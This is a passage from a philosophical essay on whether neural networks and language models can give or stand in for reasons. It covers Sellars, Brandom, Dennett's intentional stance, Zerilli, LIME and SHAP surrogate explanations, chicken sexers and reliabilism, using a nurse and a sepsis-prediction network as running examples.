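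When the nurse says that the infant has sepsis, she also commits herself to his needing treatment, and she cannot consistently add that he is well enough to go home. The doctor may repeat her claim to the parents and refer them back to her if they question it. If a blood test comes back negative, she has to withdraw the claim or defend it, perhaps by pointing out that such tests miss some infections. If she does neither, her colleagues will stop taking her word.

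In Brandom's account, responding reliably is not enough for understanding. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it saw something red, but it would not have the concept of red, because it could not conclude that the thing was coloured or that it was not green. Likewise, something counts as a reason because of what follows from it and what conflicts with it. People settle what follows and what conflicts by challenging one another, so an investigator would not find the answers by looking at a single brain.

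Brandom and McDowell disagree about people who cannot vouch for their own reliability. Brandom thinks Sellars demanded too much, because if the nurse had to reason from her own inclination to the conclusion that the infant was ill, she would be inferring his illness, not observing it. For Brandom, it is enough that a scorekeeper can infer the illness from the nurse's alarm, even if she doesn't consider herself reliable. McDowell replies that a claim can rest on other knowledge without being a conclusion drawn from it. Someone who says a cloth is green can support this by saying the light is good, even though she did not deduce the colour from the light.

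The disagreement matters for a newly qualified nurse who is highly accurate but doesn't know it. On Brandom's view, a doctor who had studied her record could credit her with knowledge, whereas Sellars and McDowell would say she does not yet have it, at least in the full sense.

### Lewis and Anscombe

Before Sellars wrote, C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian author, had reached a much stronger conclusion. In *Miracles* (1947), he argued that if naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, is true, then no belief has any rational standing, including the belief in naturalism. He reasoned that a belief has no rational standing if irrational causes fully explain it, and that under naturalism such causes fully explain every belief, since thoughts ultimately result from the movements of atoms. Lewis wanted to show that human reason must come from God.

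His premise about irrational causes is plausible in everyday cases. Suppose two people avoid a neighbour's dog. One saw it bite a postman last month, and the other has feared all dogs since one knocked him over at age four. Once we learn about the childhood accident, we no longer treat the second person's fear as a sign that this dog is dangerous.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis in a paper she read to Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. She pointed out that he had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Wishful thinking is irrational and tends to produce false beliefs, whereas the firing of neurons is non-rational and implies nothing about whether a belief is sound. She also asked what Lewis could mean by calling reasoning "valid" or "invalid". People draw that distinction by examining arguments, and they could still do so whatever they discovered about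 brains.

Anscombe's most important criticism was that "why" and "because" have several senses. If Peter is boiling water, "because he wants a cup of tea" may be a complete answer in a kitchen but no answer in a physics lesson. Similarly, explaining what caused a belief and stating its grounds answer different questions, so one does not exclude the other. If someone has good reasons and they are "genuinely his reasons", she wrote, his thought is rational "whatever causal statements we make about him".

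Lewis accepted much of this and rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. He now began by distinguishing two uses of "because". "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives the cause of the illness. "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground for believing he is ill, since staying in bed did not make him ill. Lewis argued that reasoning requires a person to hold a belief because he sees the ground for it. He thought that seeing the ground would make no difference if earlier physical events were enough to produce the belief.

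The 1947 argument shows, at most, that learning where a belief came from can destroy our confidence in it. It doesn't show that every physical origin has this effect. A pocket calculator works by electrical causes alone, yet it is right when it gives 56 as the answer to 7 × 8. Anscombe established that a belief can have both physical causes and good grounds, but she did not say what makes reasons someone's own. Davidson later answered that question by appealing to causation.

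Lewis's 1960 argument relies on the same gap. Anscombe later wrote that the new chapter did more justice to the depth of the problem, though she still found much in it to criticise. Lewis was right that someone who reasons has to be moved by seeing the grounds, but to refute naturalism he also needed to show that seeing a ground cannot be a physical event. He observed that thoughts, unlike events in general, are about things and can be true or false. This does not prove that no brain event could have these features. If Davidson is right that mental events are physical events, the nurse's noticing of the mottled skin can be one of the physical causes of her suspicion.

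### Whether a different kind of explanation needs a different basis

Reasons and neurons belong to different kinds of explanation, but this does not rule out something in the brain being the basis of a reason. "Checkmate" is not a term of physics. Chess can be played with wooden or ivory pieces or on a screen, and an expert on wood could not define checkmate from that expertise alone. But once the rules are fixed, the position of the pieces and whose turn it is determine whether a king is in checkmate. Facts about justification could depend on physical facts in the same way, even if nobody could translate one into the other.

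A wooden king can be in check only under the rules of chess. Similarly, if Sellars and Brandom are right, the activity in the nurse's brain amounts to a justified suspicion only in a setting that includes her training, the infant in front of her and the standards of medicine. A brain scan leaves out that setting. Sellars and Brandom can deny that neural activity justifies anything by itself and still accept that it is part of what makes her judgement justified.

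Sellars himself combined the two ideas. In his 1956 essay, an adult's ability to give reasons rests on "a long history of acquiring and manifesting verbal habits", which a psychologist could explain causally. In "A Semantical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem" (1953), he distinguished causal from logical reducibility. A scientist might explain why a man says he ought to keep a promise by describing his upbringing, without saying herself what he ought to do. But "he ought to keep it" would still not mean the same as any statement about his upbringing. In 1962 Sellars wrote that when we say what a person thought it his duty to do, "One does, indeed, describe him, but one does something more."

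McDowell has also moderated his position. He admits that *Mind and World* gave the impression that people can make sense of things in only two ways, by reasons or by laws of nature like those of mechanics. Biology, for example, need not explain things the way physics does. He still holds that explanation by reasons is unlike every other kind.

Neither philosopher's account settles which physical systems can respond to reasons. The claim that justification depends on the brain but does not reduce to it leaves open what a brain must be able to do to respond to reasons, and whether a machine could do it too.

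### Whether language models can take part

The network on the ward produces only a score. A language model, a neural network trained to produce text, can also produce what look like reasons. If the doctor asked one why it suspected sepsis, it might cite the infant's swinging temperature, and if he replied that the chart belonged to another baby, it might withdraw the claim. It would then appear to be taking part in Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons.

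Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (*Philosophy & Technology*), argues from Brandom's theory that any AI system able to play this game would belong in the space of reasons. He denies that the extreme complexity of neural networks prevents this. That seems right, since the doctor does not inspect the nurse's neurons before he asks for her reasons. But Marchettoni's conclusion is conditional, and philosophers disagree about what playing the game requires.

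Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that making an assertion takes more than responding in the right ways. He relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely conforming to one. Sellars made the same point by noting that if every regularity counted as following a rule, thunder would follow a rule by coming after lightning. Sambrotta grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but he holds that they only simulate assertion because they undertake no commitments. He also rejects the suggestion that a chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesman does, because usually no identifiable person vouches for what it says.

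Sambrotta emphasizes that children learn to speak among adults who correct them and treat them as answerable for what they say, whereas language models learn which words tend to follow which. Developers do correct models, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer, but *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these rewards only superficially resemble giving reasons. This difference in training is real, but it may not settle whether a machine could give reasons. The child in Sellars's account also begins with verbal habits that fall short of knowledge, and her ability to give reasons develops from them. Anyone who thinks the same could never happen in a machine needs to explain what would prevent it.

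Sambrotta's point about accountability is harder to answer. A nurse who raises too many false alarms loses her colleagues' trust and perhaps her job. When a language model gives a bad reason, the hospital or the developer has to answer for it. *Asymmetric Communication* describes the resulting division of labour, in which models propose moves in the game and people decide what standing those moves have. This division may not be permanent, because players in Brandom's game acquire commitments partly because others treat them as committed. People could start treating a system that way, especially one that kept track of its claims and corrected them when they conflicted.

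The evidence from conversations is thin. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied Brandom's standard to one short answer from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He concluded that the model was a tool within the space of reasons and not clearly a participant. A single answer can reveal little about commitment, which shows mainly in how a speaker responds to challenges. A better test would present a model with good and bad objections to its earlier claims. If it gave up sound claims as readily as unsound ones, it would be responding to pressure and not to reasons.

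Sambrotta would not accept even a perfect result as proof of understanding, since he holds that output alone cannot establish it. He cites a less demanding recent proposal, a 2026 paper by Simonelli in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, on which conceptual understanding does not require sentience. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explore Brandom's theory of meaning as a framework for understanding language models. However, a theory could explain what a model's words mean without implying that the model is answerable for them.

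## The view that an explanation need only make behaviour intelligible and predictable

A chess player can often guess a computer's next move by asking what it is trying to do and what it knows, without deciding whether it really wants or knows anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of belief on this practice. Another philosopher, John Zerilli, has since used the theory to argue that people can often judge a neural network's decision from a short explanation that leaves out most of how the network works.

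### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the physical stance bases her prediction on the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could trace the electricity through the circuits until the computer printed its move, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do this. People mostly use the physical stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

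Someone who takes the design stance towards a chess computer ignores its physics and assumes that each part will do its job. If they know the program, they can work through its instructions and predict the computer's response to any move, as long as nothing breaks down. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

The player can still take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She assumes that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose the best move, and then she works out what that move is. Her prediction will fail if a weakness in the program makes it play badly, or if she is not good enough at chess to find the best move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds that the stance is useful even when it doesn't single out one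 move, because it may leave only half a dozen plausible ones.

Dennett regards the choice of stance as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when she plays against the computer, the design stance when she improves it and the physical stance when she repairs it. Likewise, a technician on the ward might check whether a sensor has come loose, while the doctor treats the network as "thinking" that the infant's heart rate is a sign of infection.

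### What it takes to have a belief

In 1971 Dennett said it made no difference whether people called the computer's states beliefs or something else. In *True Believers* he makes the bolder claim that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. To apply the stance, an observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. The system's actual beliefs are those in the most predictive interpretation of this kind.

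This standard seems to admit too many explanations. A lectern behaves exactly as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answers that we learn nothing from this interpretation, because we already knew the lectern would stay where it was. With people, animals and some computers, the intentional stance lets observers make predictions they could not practically make otherwise.

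That answer may seem to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance, so it may seem that, as far as they were concerned, humans would have no beliefs. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, but he could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, through countless other movements. Whether the intentional stance works is therefore a matter of fact, even though people can choose whether to take it.

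Dennett also holds that beliefs, understood in this way, have effects. His example in *Real Patterns* (1991) is a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take it to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does. Dennett thinks that finding a pattern that supports such predictions is already finding a cause, whereas Davidson's critics wanted to know which properties of a brain event caused the behaviour.

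A thermostat barely passes Dennett's test. An engineer could connect the same device to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed instead, so little about the device makes its states beliefs about temperature. If it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and shop around for fuel, it would be much harder to find another job it could do unchanged. Dennett thinks a state gets its definite content from such connections to the world. The network on the ward, which takes in a few readings and puts out a score, seems closer to the thermostat than to the nurse.

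### Zerilli's case for short explanations

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli applies Dennett's idea to people who want to know whether an automated decision about them was justified. He argues that they often need only an explanation that cites something like beliefs and desires and accurately tracks what the system does. He claims only that something in a network can play the role that a belief plays when we interpret a person, not that networks literally have beliefs.

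His argument begins with how people judge human decisions. Suppose a council bans tall buildings. Residents would learn more from hearing that the council wanted to protect the area's parks and believed tall buildings would spoil them than from seeing scans of every councillor's brain during the vote. The short explanation lets people understand why the council acted, while a complete one would have so much detail that the reason would be hard to find.

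An explanation must also make behaviour predictable. If the council banned the buildings to protect the parks, it should object less to a tower that would not affect any park. Zerilli says that such predictions verify an explanation by showing whether the factors in it actually influenced the behaviour. Prediction alone would not be enough, since someone could simulate a system perfectly and still not know why it behaves as it does.

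Zerilli's main example is a neural network that assesses whether prisoners are likely to reoffend if released. It takes in 80 facts about each prisoner, which correspond to beliefs about the case. Its training has given it generalisations, which correspond to beliefs about offenders. One might be that a prisoner is high-risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the offender is over 21. Someone who knew this rule could predict that the network would class a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. The network's "desire" is simply to assign accurate scores. A human parole officer might secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release, but Zerilli thinks a network of this kind has no such ulterior motives.

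Zerilli thinks a few such beliefs can be enough to predict what a complicated system will do. As evidence he cites a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of a risk assessment tool that used 137 variables. They found that a model using only the offender's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool. But two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual offenders, so the study doesn't show that anyone could predict the tool's scores from those two facts.

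A good explanation in Zerilli's sense can reveal that a decision was bad. If an explanation showed that the parole network treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, a prisoner could challenge his score on that basis without knowing the network's weights. The explanation supplies the information needed to assess the decision, but the standards for assessing it come from elsewhere, such as the law on parole.

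Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need to know more about how a system works, most clearly when the short explanation predicts its behaviour badly. Engineers also need more detail to repair or improve a system. He suggests, more tentatively, that people may expect a fuller account of very simple systems, whose outputs hardly amount to decisions.

Zerilli's most interesting exception concerns explanations that are accurate but puzzling. A system might predict that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. The likely reason for the correlation is that doctors treat them more aggressively. A hospital that knew only that the system rated these patients as lower risk might send them home, and so deprive them of the treatment that had been saving them. To assess the system's advice, doctors need to know why the correlation exists. Sometimes nobody knows, and then even a detailed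 account of the system may not help them decide whether to follow its advice. Even so, he thinks it would be rash to reject a finding merely because it is counterintuitive.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

Zerilli's argument depends on being able to find out what a network's generalisations are. One way is to build a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this for one decision at a time. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes the procedure:

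1. Take the case that needs explaining, such as a refused loan application.
2. Make many altered copies of it, for example with a different salary or total debt.
3. Run each copy through the original model and record the result.
4. Fit a simple linear model to these results, giving the most weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Report which features have the largest effect in the linear model.

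A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results, so a person can see how much each feature counts. For a photograph, LIME greys out parts of the picture. In the best-known example, a classifier was good at telling wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. For text, LIME removes words and puts them back. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted messages into "Christian" and "Atheism" with 92.4 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on a quirk of the dataset and would have failed on ordinary documents.

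An invented lending model shows what a surrogate keeps and loses. The bank calculates a score by multiplying the applicant's income, in tens of thousands of pounds, by one minus the share of it that goes on debts. It approves anyone who scores 3 or more.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | £80,000 |
| Debt share | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 |
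| Decision | Refused | Approved |
| Slope for income | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Slope for debt share | −4 | −8 |

The slopes are how fast the score changes as one feature changes and the other stays the same. An extra £10,000 a year would add 0.5 to A's score but 0.8 to B's, because B keeps more of each pound. Cutting the debt share by a tenth of income would add 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, because B's income is larger. If LIME tried small changes around each applicant, it would find roughly these slopes and produce two different linear models:

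- Near A: score ≈ 2 + 0.5 × income − 4 × debt share
- Near B: score ≈ 1.6 + 0.8 × income − 8 × debt share

Each model is accurate for applicants similar to the one it describes, though the bank applies a single rule to everyone. A's model correctly predicts that she would qualify if she earned £60,000 with the same debt share. It is wrong for someone very different, such as an applicant who earns £120,000 and has a debt share of 0.8. His real score is 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the bank would refuse him, but A's model gives him 4.8.

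SHAP, another widely used method, calculates how much each feature contributed to the difference between this applicant's score and a baseline. It is based on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's proposal for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. What a member adds may depend on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join.

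Suppose A is the baseline and the bank wants to explain why B scored 4.4 points more. Raising the income first, from £40,000 to £80,000, takes the score from 2 to 4, and then lowering the debt share takes it to 6.4. In this order, income contributes 2 points and debt 2.4. Lowering the debt share first takes the score from 2 to 3.2, and raising the income then takes it to 6.4, so debt contributes 1.2 and income 3.2. Averaging the two orders gives income 2.6 points and debt 1.8, which add up to 4.4. In practice, the baseline usually comes from many applicants rather than one. Ten features can be changed in 3,628,800 orders, so in practice programs estimate the averages.

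For B, SHAP ranks income above debt, while in LIME an extra £10,000 of income counts exactly as much as cutting the debt share by a tenth. Neither result is a mistake, because LIME describes what would happen if B's circumstances changed slightly, and SHAP describes how B came to score more than A. A bank that sent B only a list of "the most important factors" would hide this difference.

LIME's results also depend on which altered copies the program happens to generate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling adds uncertainty, so a user may have reason to doubt the explanation as well as the model.

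### Whether surrogates only rationalise

Some critics think surrogates do not explain anything. Boris Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call them "fool's gold". They object that the reasons a surrogate offers may not be the actual reasons for the decision, or even causally related to them. Surrogates therefore leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works.

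Fleisher restates the objection more carefully, as the claim that a surrogate probably does not provide much understanding of the original model because it calculates something different and sometimes gives different answers. He accepts that surrogates differ from the original in both ways. They have to, because a simple model that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. But he denies that these differences prevent understanding, since scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in the same two ways.

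The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real molecules are like this. A more accurate equation allows for their interactions, but students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases. Biologists who study why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours use a far less realistic model, in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

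Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies are idealisations of this kind. Its linear model is simple enough to understand. When LIME greys out part of a photograph, it treats that part as having no influence, which is strictly false but shows the viewer that the part made no important difference. LIME also considers only small changes, which focuses the explanation on what an applicant could realistically do, such as earn slightly more.

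This is a good answer to the claim that surrogates can never explain. LIME repeatedly changes the inputs and records the model's outputs, whereas a person who rationalises need not check her story against anything. In the lending example, A's explanation is about the bank's actual rule, even though that rule never adds income and debt together.

The comparison with science is weaker for deciding how far to trust a particular explanation. Physicists know under what conditions the ideal gas law breaks down. An applicant who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know how far she can rely on it, and Zerilli notes that critics have attacked LIME over how to define the region it covers. LIME warns users when it cannot find a reasonably faithful linear model, but that warning doesn't show where a good model stops working.

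Fleisher concedes that methods such as LIME and SHAP often identify different features as most important, and that some are vulnerable to deliberate deception. A dishonest lender could, for instance, build a system that detected LIME's artificial applicants and treated them fairly while discriminating against real ones. He replies that the field is young and that people should judge surrogates as they judge scientific models, by how well they predict and explain. He therefore defends surrogates in principle, without establishing how many of those in use meet that standard.

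### When two interpretations predict equally well

If an explanation need only make behaviour intelligible and predictable, two explanations could both meet the standard and still conflict. Sometimes the conflict is only apparent. Multiplying income by one minus the debt share gives the income left after debts, so the bank's rule amounts to lending to anyone with at least £30,000 left. A has £20,000 left and B has £64,000. One explanation refers to the debt share and the other to the income left over, but both predict the same decision for every possible applicant. Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person's words to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

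Other conflicts matter a great deal. Suppose nearly all the bank's low-income applicants live in one district. "The bank refuses people with low incomes" and "the bank refuses people from that district" might predict its past decisions equally well, though only the first looks like a legitimate reason for refusing a loan. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which an explanation cites race although the model used only age and criminal history, which were correlated with race. He calls the explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately.

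That concession is awkward for him, because prediction was supposed to verify that the cited factors influenced the decision. Prediction can do this only if it covers cases in which the factors vary independently. For example, an investigator could submit applications that differ in district but not in income and see whether the decision changes. *Grokking the intentional stance* makes a related point, that an interpretation meant to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations should mirror the causes of that behaviour as closely as possible. So a strict enough demand for prediction brings back much of the concern with causes that the view seemed to avoid.

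Dennett thinks that no such testing would settle some conflicts. In *Real Patterns* he imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella's beliefs and desires differently. They mostly make the same predictions, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Brown was right about that, but Jones may have done better on other occasions, such as when Ella ordered lobster and Brown had expected steak. Each treats his own failures as noise. If their records are equally good over the long run and neither can improve his interpretation, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believed.

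Dennett grants that a closer look at Ella's brain just before her death might have favoured Brown, but says that this would mean giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. He had also written in 1981 that radically different but equally good interpretations are "practically negligible" for people, since human behaviour is so rich that one interpretation usually proves better than its rivals.

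Two interpretations may predict equally well more often when observers have seen only a narrow range of behaviour. One doctor might think that the nurse responds to signs of infection, and another that she has been overcautious since she missed a case. Both could predict her alarms equally well over a year and yet disagree about why she raised tonight's. Neither could tell from their overall records whether to take this alarm as evidence that the infant is ill. Davidson would say that one of them may be right about what moved her, and that experiments such as the altered films could help to show which. Dennett could welcome the same experiments as further tests of prediction. If both interpretations still predicted equally well, he would have to say that there may be no fact about which was her reason, and the doctor would have to decide on the blood test by looking at the infant.

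## The view that a proven record can replace an explanation

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after they hatch, because feeding males, which will never lay eggs, wastes money. Skilled workers called chicken sexers can do it by glancing at a chick's rear end. They interest philosophers because many say they often don't know how they can tell. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, repeats one sexer's remark about a difficult bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." If such reports are accurate, people can know things without being able to give any reason for them. A hospital might then trust the nurse's alarm, or the network's, simply because it is usually right.

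### What chicken sexers can and cannot say

The philosophers' story is only partly true of real chick sexers. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, looking at each for about half a second. When they asked him to mark the important area in photographs, he circled the bead, a swelling about the size of a pinhead. They noticed that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or curves inwards in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference, and some other sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

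Biederman and Shiffrar then tested whether this rule helped beginners. They showed 18 photographs to students and academics who had never sexed a chick, and gave some of them a sheet, which took about a minute to read, explaining where to look and what shape to look for. Those who read it improved from 60.5 per cent correct to 84 per cent, compared with an average of 72 per cent for five professionals. A group that took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time.

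This doesn't mean that anyone can become an expert in a minute, because the photographs came from an article about rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape better. The professionals said that, at their best, they were right about 99 per cent of the time at work. The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. Beginners and professionals found different pictures difficult before the beginners read the sheet (the correlation was 0.21), but mostly the same ones afterwards (0.82). The shape of the bead therefore seems to account for much of what the professionals respond to.

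None of the professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams like these in training. They had learned by sorting live chicks, which an expert then checked. They said it took about ten weeks to reach 95 per cent accuracy and several years to master the rarest types. When they disagreed about a bird, they cut it open. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone less than about 97 per cent accurate would have owed the hatchery money.

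A chick sexer may be unable to say how she identified a particular chick's sex, even though a rule covers most chicks. But she knows very well how reliable she is. Hatcheries trusted sexers because they counted the mistakes, long before psychologists wrote the rule down.

### Reliabilism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave the best-known philosophical defence of relying on such people. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. He did not assume, as philosophers often had, that someone with a justified belief could say what justified it. His theory, called reliabilism, explains why we trust sight, memory and careful reasoning but not guesswork or wishful thinking. It also allows for degrees of justification. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than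 someone who glimpses one in the distance, because people make fewer mistakes at close range.

The theory fits much of everyday knowledge. People often remember a fact after they have forgotten how they learned it, and Goldman thinks they may still be justified in believing it. Horsey points out that hardly anyone could say how they recognise a chair or a tiger. If justification required a stated reason, these beliefs and the nurse's would all be unjustified.

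Sellars had used the thermometer to argue that reliability is not enough for knowledge, but David Armstrong, in his 1973 book, used the same comparison to support the view that it is enough. Goldman also held that the nurse needs no view about her own accuracy. On his view, her suspicion is justified if twenty years on the ward have made her response to sick infants reliable, whether or not she can explain it to the doctor.

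Goldman admits that his theory does not solve one difficulty. The process that produces a belief belongs to many kinds at once, and some kinds are more reliable than others. The nurse formed her suspicion by looking at an infant, which could also be described more narrowly as looking at an infant in dim light at the end of a night shift. She might be right nine times out of ten in general and only six times out of ten on nights like that. Goldman thinks we normally sort processes into broad kinds, but he could not say exactly how. Anyone who cites a record faces the same difficulty, because they have to decide which past cases belong in it.

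### Norman the clairvoyant

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour put forward a counterexample to reliabilism. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other support for the belief. Reliabilism seems to imply that Norman is justified. BonJour thinks he is not, because the belief is irrational and irresponsible from Norman's own point of view.

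Goldman could reply that a reliable process does not justify a belief if the person has evidence that the process is unreliable, and that Norman presumably has plenty of evidence that nobody is clairvoyant. But BonJour specified that Norman has no such evidence. Goldman later seemed less confident of this reply, according to Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* (2006).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes two other replies to the Norman case. In the first, also from Goldman, people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the unreliable list, such as extrasensory perception, so they judge Norman unjustified even when they are told that his power works. This may explain their reaction, but it does not show whether it is correct. In the second, the philosopher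 Jack Lyons adds the condition that a belief reached without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints, as eyesight does. We tend to imagine that Norman acquired his power suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste, in which case it would fail this test, while the nurse's ability to spot illness would pass.

Zalabardo doubts that the example proves much. Many people find clairvoyance so hard to believe in that they may be unable to imagine Norman's power as real, even in a story. He also questions whether Norman is irresponsible. He describes Clara, who is lost in the market in Marrakech and feels sure that her hotel is to the right. She ought to look at a map if she has one, but if she has no map and nobody to ask, she has done her best, and it would be unfair to call her irresponsible for trusting her sense of direction. Norman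 may likewise have had no way to check.

Clara's example defends her own conduct, but it gives nobody else a reason to follow her unless somebody knows how often her sense of direction is right. If Norman compared his next hundred beliefs about the President's whereabouts with the newspapers and found nearly all of them correct, he would have an ordinary reason to trust the next one, and BonJour's objection would no longer apply. The objection is to reliability that nobody has checked. It gives a hospital good reason not to rely on an untested network, but it doesn't apply to a hospital that has tested its network.

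### When experience produces a reliable intuition

Often there is no complete record, and we can only ask whether an expert was in a position to become reliable. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuitive judgement and Gary Klein for studying the skill of people such as firefighters, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) the two psychologists agreed on what an expert needs to become reliable. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback on her judgements. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy.

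Chicken sexers meet both conditions. The shape of the bead nearly always indicates the sex, and a trainee finds out within moments whether she was right.

The nurse's case is less clear. Sepsis does produce visible signs that she can learn, but a cold infant can also look mottled. Her feedback is slower and has gaps. Doctors mostly test the infants who have worried somebody, so she hears more about her false alarms than about the cases that nobody suspected. An infant she wrongly suspects may receive antibiotics and go home well, which can look like a success. An infant whose infection she missed may move to a different hospital before anyone discovers it. Her twenty years are good evidence that she has learned something, but not that she has learned to recognise every kind of septic infant.

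The network faces the same environment, but it can use regularities that no nurse would notice. Its feedback comes mainly during training, from records of which past infants had sepsis. If those records contain only the infections that doctors found, the doctors' oversights become part of what the network learns. After training, its weights usually stay fixed until engineers retrain it, so it doesn't learn from its mistakes on the ward. But engineers can run it on thousands of past cases in an afternoon, which nobody could do with the nurse. Because they can measure how well it performs, they have less need to judge it by its training.

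### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people who ask AI systems for explanations are usually asking for the wrong thing. They hold that an explanation of a decision should give the motivating reasons behind it. Methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide these reasons but cannot, because they only approximate the original system. A justification needs only normative reasons in favour of the decision, which people can give without knowing what happened inside the system.

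They illustrate this with Tom, who needs a kidney and wants to know why an algorithm placed him so low in the queue. A list of the factors that mattered most in a surrogate model would not tell him whether his place is fair. To judge that, someone has to compare how badly the patients need a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed and how many years of healthy life it would bring, and make sure race plays no part. Babic and colleagues think people should do this reasoning themselves, because facts about what most people prefer do not settle what is right.

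Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Paracetamol shows that it is not necessary, since doctors have prescribed the drug for decades and scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London had argued similarly in 2019 that opaque decisions are common in medicine, and that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, checking that a method works can matter more than explaining how. Babic and colleagues cite him for the point that trust in a drug rests largely on clinical trials and on the institutions that run and review them. They add that institutions can abuse this trust, and that nobody would trust a drug approved by an agency with no interest in patients' safety.

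To show that understanding is not sufficient, they imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs. It weighs all the right factors, but it also reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would indeed trust it less. But the example also supports the demand for explanation, because the patients discover the arbitrary rule only by seeing how the algorithm works. If it were opaque, they might go on trusting it when they shouldn't.

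Their comparison with the law has a similar weakness. When an American federal appeals court reviews a case, it usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the judge made a legal error. The appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but she reviews the reasons in his written opinion, not his motives. Babic and colleagues conclude that a decision should be judged by whether it is justifiable, not by what caused it. Yet they grant that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. In a close case, a judge who took a bribe could write an opinion with no legal error, and the appeals court would still want to know about the bribe. So people can have grounds to distrust a decision because of its cause, even when the reasons for it are good.

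Babic and colleagues say a system can be trusted if it is both reliable and justifiable. A good record bears mainly on reliability, and they do not claim that it is enough. An algorithm could predict perfectly which patients would survive a transplant and still distribute the kidneys unjustly.

### What 300 correct cases show

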